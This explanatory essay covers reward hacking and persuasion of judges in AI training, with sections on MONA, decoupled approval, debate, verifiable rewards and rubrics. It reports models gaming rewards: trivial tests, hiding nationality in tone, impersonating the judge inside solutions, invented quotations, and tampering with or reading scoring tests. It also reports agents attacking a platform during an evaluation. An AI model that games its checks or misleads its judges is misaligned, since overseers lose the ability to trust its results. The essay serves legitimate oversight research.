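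The forecast addresses the weakness of short-sighted training that Carroll and colleagues illustrated with clickbait. An overseer who expects clickbait to drive users away can give it a low rating immediately. The agent also gains nothing by preparing a trick that earns reward later, because later rewards don't count towards the current action. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control its current reward and approval but not any future state or reward.

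In one MONA experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program to pass them. A model checked whether each test was correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, thorough tests. MONA used the same rewards but gave the agent no credit at the first step for making the second step easier. The agent trained this way earned a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on the thorough tests.

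In another experiment, the agent had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the rewritten version. The researchers had made up the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. The ordinary agent never mentioned nationality, but unlike the MONA agent, it learned to describe the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then used the tone to decide.

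MONA's drawback is that the agent can learn only plans whose value the overseer can see in advance. In AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, its 37th move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA would have had difficulty finding it. In Go, this limit would only be a disadvantage, because the rules score the result correctly however strange the moves are. Where the reward can be wrong, a plan that nobody understands may be brilliant or may be exploiting a mistake in the reward. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, but present it as preparation for much more capable ones.

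For a chatbot, MONA would remove the reward for making a user more receptive early in a conversation to get a better rating at the end. Williams and colleagues' training did reward this, because it gave every response the label of its whole conversation. But in their therapy and politics settings the model wrote only one response, so MONA would have changed nothing there.

### Foresight or hindsight?

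Liang and colleagues want the judge to see outcomes before she rates, whereas Farquhar and colleagues want her to rate without seeing them. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when approval depends on outcomes. They passed the rewritten application to a frozen copy of the decision-maker and used the result of its decision as the approval. The agent learned to signal the nationality through the tone again, because this led the frozen model to the profitable answer. They expect the same problem when a person acts out the rest of a plan, since the agent could nudge her towards the steps it needs. A chatbot that advises a user and earns reward from the results of her decision could influence her in much the same way.

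The two groups worry about different mistakes. Liang and colleagues' customer can't predict whether a claim is true but can easily recognize a bad purchase afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues' overseer may not recognize a bad result, because the agent has reached it by a route she doesn't understand or has interfered with what she sees. The evidence favours hindsight for a shopping assistant. But when an agent can tamper with the results, an outcome that looks good may be weak evidence that it is good, and Farquhar and colleagues argue that foresight would be the safer choice for future superhuman systems. MONA does not prevent sycophancy in single responses, which they would leave to other methods.

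### A response is also a message to its judge

In the apple-collecting world, a supervisor can rate the action "throw the block" without anyone throwing a block. Decoupled approval depends on this separation between describing an action and carrying it out. But when a chatbot answers a question, the action is the text itself, so a judge can't rate a persuasive answer without reading it and being persuaded by it.

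Decoupling a chatbot would mean sending the user one response, a, and having a judge rate another, k. Her score can then be written as

score = δ(k) + c(a) + b(k)

where δ(k) is the score that k deserves, c(a) is any lasting effect of the sent response on her mood or beliefs, and b(k) is how far k itself misleads her as she reads it. Because a and k are independent, c(a) drops out of the average update, just as the corruption from the blocks did. But b(k) stays, since training raises or lowers the probability of the same response that produced it.

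Suppose an honest answer deserves a score of 6 and a wrong but convincing one deserves 3, but the convincing one misleads the judge into adding 4 points. If the responses already sent have put the judge in a good mood that adds 2 points on average, the honest answer gets 8 and the wrong one gets 9. Without the good mood, they would get 6 and 7. Decoupling stops the policy from earning anything by improving the judge's mood, but the wrong answer still scores 1 point higher.

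This is worse than the self-aggrandizing actions in the apple world. There, tampering raised its own rating only if the agent happened to be tampering while that action was being rated, so an agent that rarely tampered got little benefit. But the judge reads a persuasive answer every time she rates it, so the policy gets the full advantage whenever it writes one, even if it almost never does.

Decoupling still helps in conversations. If a chatbot gradually makes a user more trusting, she may rate everything it writes more highly, and decoupling removes the reward for building that trust. It works less well if earlier messages prepare her to accept a particular claim. Those messages raise ratings only for answers that make the claim, and the policy that wrote the messages is likely to write such answers again.

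MONA has the same limit. A judge who forecasts the effects of an answer has to rely partly on information in the answer. Farquhar and colleagues note that the agent still has an incentive to make the rater believe its action will turn out well. They also allow the agent to explain its action before the rater scores it, as chatbots often do within their answers, but warn that this can make it easier to win approval for a bad action.

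The judge could instead rate a short description of the answer, such as "Recommends the $1,010 television," which is less persuasive than three friendly paragraphs about it. But the policy could still influence her if it wrote the description, and if somebody else wrote it, the answer may mislead that person. A description also leaves out much of what she is supposed to judge, such as whether the explanation was clear and the tone kind.

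Removing every effect that reading an answer has on a judge would be undesirable, because a good explanation should persuade her, as it usually persuaded Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers. But a convincing false explanation also raises the score, and a judge who knows only what is in the answer may not be able to tell it from a sound one.

The delivered television helps because it is evidence that didn't come from the chatbot. Many requests lead to nothing that would show, for example, whether a summary left out the main point or whether a user was right to end a friendship. In those cases the judge needs another source of evidence, such as an opponent who looks for mistakes in the answer or a program that checks it.

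## Restoring an opponent or a fixed scoring rule

AlphaZero learned from an opponent that exploited its mistakes and from rules that scored the result. Ordinary RLHF has neither, but developers can add either. In debate, a second model criticizes the answer before the judge decides. Developers can also replace the judge with a program that checks answers automatically.

### Two models and a judge

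Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two models, Alice and Bob, on the following game:

1. Both read a question and state their answers.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge reads the debate and decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner gains what the loser loses.

Nobody assigns them sides, so both may defend the same answer. Once trained, a model can answer questions without holding a debate.

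In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who had seen only the two answers might have picked Bali because it sounds warmer, without thinking about her passport.

Irving and colleagues describe AlphaZero as a debate in which the rules of Go replace the human judge. A novice who can't tell whether one of AlphaZero's moves is good can ask a second copy for its best reply, have the first copy respond, and continue until the game ends and she only has to count the score. Similarly, a debate is supposed to continue until it reaches a claim the judge can check herself.

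In theory, this lets a weak judge settle very hard questions. Suppose Alice claims there are 80,000 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and at least one of those counts must be wrong. Bob points to a half with a wrong count, Alice splits it again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime and whether Alice's counts add up.

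This argument assumes perfect play. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, points out that the original theory also assumed the honest debater could carry out an exponential number of computing steps. The paper presents a version in which the honest debater needs far less computation.

Irving and colleagues ran one small experiment, using pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a network that saw only six pixels of each picture. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance, the judge sided with the honest debater 88.9% of the time. The liar could mislead only by choosing among the picture's real pixels, whereas a language model can also invent a quotation.

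### Training with a critic

For years, most experiments on debate between language models tested whether debate helped judges but did not use the judges' verdicts as a reward. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was an early exception, but its debaters had to defend answers that the researchers assigned. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues instead let the model propose its own solutions. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model judges the answers.

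They trained a Google model of roughly the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen throughout. It could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon overtook it. The researchers compared three kinds of training:

- With AI feedback alone, the policy wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the share of votes in favour.
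- In debate, the same network also played a critic, who attacked the solution before the vote. If the solver earned 0.75, the critic earned 0.25. Critiques had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
- With an answer checker, a program compared the final answer with a reference answer and gave 1 or 0.

In the first two cases, the researchers used the reference answers only to measure accuracy.

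| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback alone | 72.6% | Falls |
| Debate | 74.7% | Stays close to the peak |
| Answer checker | 77.3% | Levels off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between AI feedback alone and the answer checker, though that figure is rough because the researchers ran the checker condition only once. The results after accuracy peaked matter more. With AI feedback alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and these appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. In debate, the solver did not develop this habit, though it still took shortcuts. A developer without reference answers can't see when accuracy peaks, so a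 method that stays at its peak is much safer to use.

Kenton and colleagues also tried having the judge choose the better of two solutions, as raters do in RLHF. The policy learned to exploit the judge even faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time.

Debate took more training to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch trained the solver. The researchers don't know why it didn't reach the checker's accuracy. They tested it only on mathematics, where a critic can point to a definite error. They expect a model judge to be worse at telling sound reasoning from plausible or flattering arguments on questions without a clear right answer.

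### Persuading the judge of a debate

In a debate, both sides still earn reward by persuading a judge, so adding a critic helps only if true criticism sways the judge more than false criticism does.

Suppose that a judge working alone accepts 80% of correct answers and 90% of wrong but polished ones, so training favours the polished ones. A critic then talks her out of a share q of the wrong answers she would have accepted, and a share f of the correct ones. Correct answers now earn more if

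0.8 × (1 − f) > 0.9 × (1 − q)

With q at 40% and f at 10%, she accepts 72% of correct answers and 54% of wrong ones, so training favours correct answers. If the critic discredits correct answers as often as wrong ones, so that f is also 40%, she accepts 48% of correct answers and 54% of wrong ones, and training still favours wrong answers.

Irving and colleagues' central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which would make q larger than f. They illustrate it with a photo of a cat that the judge can't see. If the honest debater describes the cat's green eye, an opponent who claims the animal is a dog has to explain the eye away, perhaps as a blade of grass, and then explain why there is no green above or below it. The liar has to support each lie with others, and the honest debater can attack any of them. In informal games with people, Irving and colleagues found it extremely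 difficult to lie successfully.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) measured something close to q and f. They had stronger models solve programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and weaker models judge the solutions with or without a critic. In three of five pairings of models, the critic reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions it rejected hardly changed. Debate did not help in the other two pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarize the criticism instead of checking it. A single critique worked as well as a longer exchange. However, these critics were free to agree with the solution and had not been trained to win.

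Debate can also help people judge more accurately. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life. People chose between two statements before and after reading a debate, and about half of them started with a false belief about the topic. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A weighted vote among several judges reached 65.3%. When a single model argued for one of the statements and answered questions, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change.

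Among model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Some of these models could already answer many of the questions correctly without a debate, so a debate could introduce errors as well as fix them.

None of these debaters had learned from the judge's verdicts, but Kenton and colleagues' critic did. In early runs without a word limit, it learned to write at great length and won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was correct. They think exploiting the judge is the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. Word limits prevented this exploitation but also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors properly.

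Kenton and colleagues instructed some critics to be honest and confirm correct solutions, but this didn't help. Those critics got more reward for attacking correct solutions and ended up behaving like the ones told to find fault. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to very short responses, critics invented quotations from the solution and wrote their claims in capital letters. Letting the solver reply made the judge more accurate, which supports the idea that refutation works, even though the solver also used capital letters and accused the critic.

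In a separate test, the critic learned only slowly when it was rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The same model quickly learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones when it was rewarded for that directly, so getting a judge to accept the right answer is a different skill from knowing it.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how much rhetoric can sway human judges. They used language models to write debates about who committed the crime in short detective stories, then rewrote one side's arguments to include unnecessary jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or repeated appeals to an early piece of information. Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit. The rewriting moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side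 was right or wrong.

The researchers left the other side's arguments unchanged, so the opponent never responded to the rewritten version. A debater who could point out the jargon or the fallacy might have cancelled some of the effect. The researchers also kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six model judges, so the average effect in ordinary debates could be smaller. But training would select for the most effective rhetoric, which could make the effect larger.

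Agents may also fail to learn the behavior that a game's incentives favor. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, studied prover-estimator debate, a later version of debate meant to handle convincing arguments that are difficult to evaluate. In theory, honest play is the stable outcome, but the agents they trained exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into exchanges that conveyed no information.

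### Answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards avoids the problem of persuasion by computing the reward with a program. For code, the program can be a set of unit tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. For a mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean, a proof checker confirms that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules.

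These programs, like the scoring rules of Go, have no beliefs or moods for the policy to influence. A function that returns the wrong number gets no reward, even if the comment above it sounds confident. This probably helps explain why the models that Wen and colleagues rewarded only for correctness misled people less.

Kenton and colleagues also noticed that reward gained from the answer checker on training problems carried over to new problems less well than reward gained from the model judge. They suggest this is because a trick that fools the judge works on almost any question, while mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. If so, a model rewarded for both may learn persuasion more easily than mathematics.

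Few requests have a checker that covers everything the user wants.

| Task | What a program can check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | Whether the final answer matches the reference | Whether the reasoning is sound |
| Formal proof | Whether every step is valid | Whether the formal statement means what was intended |
| Programming | Whether the code passes the tests | Untested inputs, and whether the code is readable |
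| Summary of a report | Its length and format | Whether it includes the main points |
| Advice about a friendship | Almost nothing | Whether the advice is good |

Developers therefore combine different kinds of reward, as DeepSeek did in the last stage of R1's training. Elasky and colleagues report that training for tasks such as creative writing and experiment design relies heavily on labels from human experts and ratings from language models. Using a model in place of a checker brings back the earlier problem. Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that a model's verdicts don't reliably track correctness when it has no reference answer, so training on them makes answers more convincing rather than more correct.

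### Written rubrics

A rubric tries to make a model's judgement more like a checker's by splitting it into small questions. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Voices, One Reward*, write the score as

S = Σ wₖ · sₖ / Σ wₖ

where sₖ is 1 if a model judges that the answer meets criterion k and 0 if not, and wₖ is the criterion's weight, from 1 for polish to 3 for a core need. An answer that meets criteria with weights of 3 and 2 but fails one with a weight of 1 scores 5/6, or about 0.83. A developer can see which criterion cost it the point, which an ordinary reward model doesn't show.

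The score can still reward the wrong thing if the list of criteria is incomplete. In one of Fu and colleagues' examples, a user asks for the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ. One model's rubric gave credit for listing all the companies and describing each one. A brief company-by-company overview, starting with Apple and Amazon, scored well. The rubric had no criterion for admitting that the request was too large for one response, or for avoiding unverifiable claims. Fu and colleagues call this rubric hacking.

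Their remedy is to have a model write criteria from five points of view, including those of a user, a teacher and a subject expert. With the strongest model they tested, this raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 64.4% to 74.5%. A small model trained on these scores did 1.7 and 3.4 points better on two tests of open-ended answers than one trained with the best single-author rubric.

Fu and colleagues call this training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but a language model still judges whether each criterion is met. A criterion like "cites the correct theorem" is fairly easy to check, but "avoids misleading implications" leaves the judge nearly as open to persuasion as a request for an overall score. Rubrics also bring people back into the process because developers often need human experts to design them, as Elasky and colleagues point out.

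### What a checker misses

The rules of Go define winning, while unit tests only sample what a program should do. A program that gives the wrong result on 1% of inputs would pass two randomly chosen tests 98% of the time. It would pass 34 such tests, the average number for Wen and colleagues' programming problems, 71% of the time. Training can make this worse because it reinforces whatever passes, including programs that fail only on untested inputs.

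Better tests narrow the gap. CodeContests+, the set of programming problems that Elasky and colleagues used, replaces the tests in an earlier set with ones that accept fewer wrong programs. Checking mathematical answers leaves a similar gap, since a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning and still get full reward.

A critic could help here by finding an input on which the program fails. Liu and colleagues mention this use of debate but add that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognizes it. With code, the judge can run the program on that input without having to trust either side.

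### When the agent can reach the scorer

AlphaGo could only choose moves, and no move could change how the game was scored. A coding agent can run commands and edit files, sometimes on the same machine as the tests that score it. If it can change the tests, it can make them pass without fixing the program. If it can only read them, it can write a program that recognizes the test inputs and prints the expected outputs.

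In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. METR's outside review of the incident, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), reports that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

Developers can hide the tests and run them on a separate machine. The agent then has to break into that machine to change the tests, but it may still work out what they check if it receives a score after every attempt. Decoupled approval could remove the reward for disabling all the tests, because every program would then pass. It would not remove the reward for a change that lets through only one kind of faulty program, if the agent also tends to write that kind.
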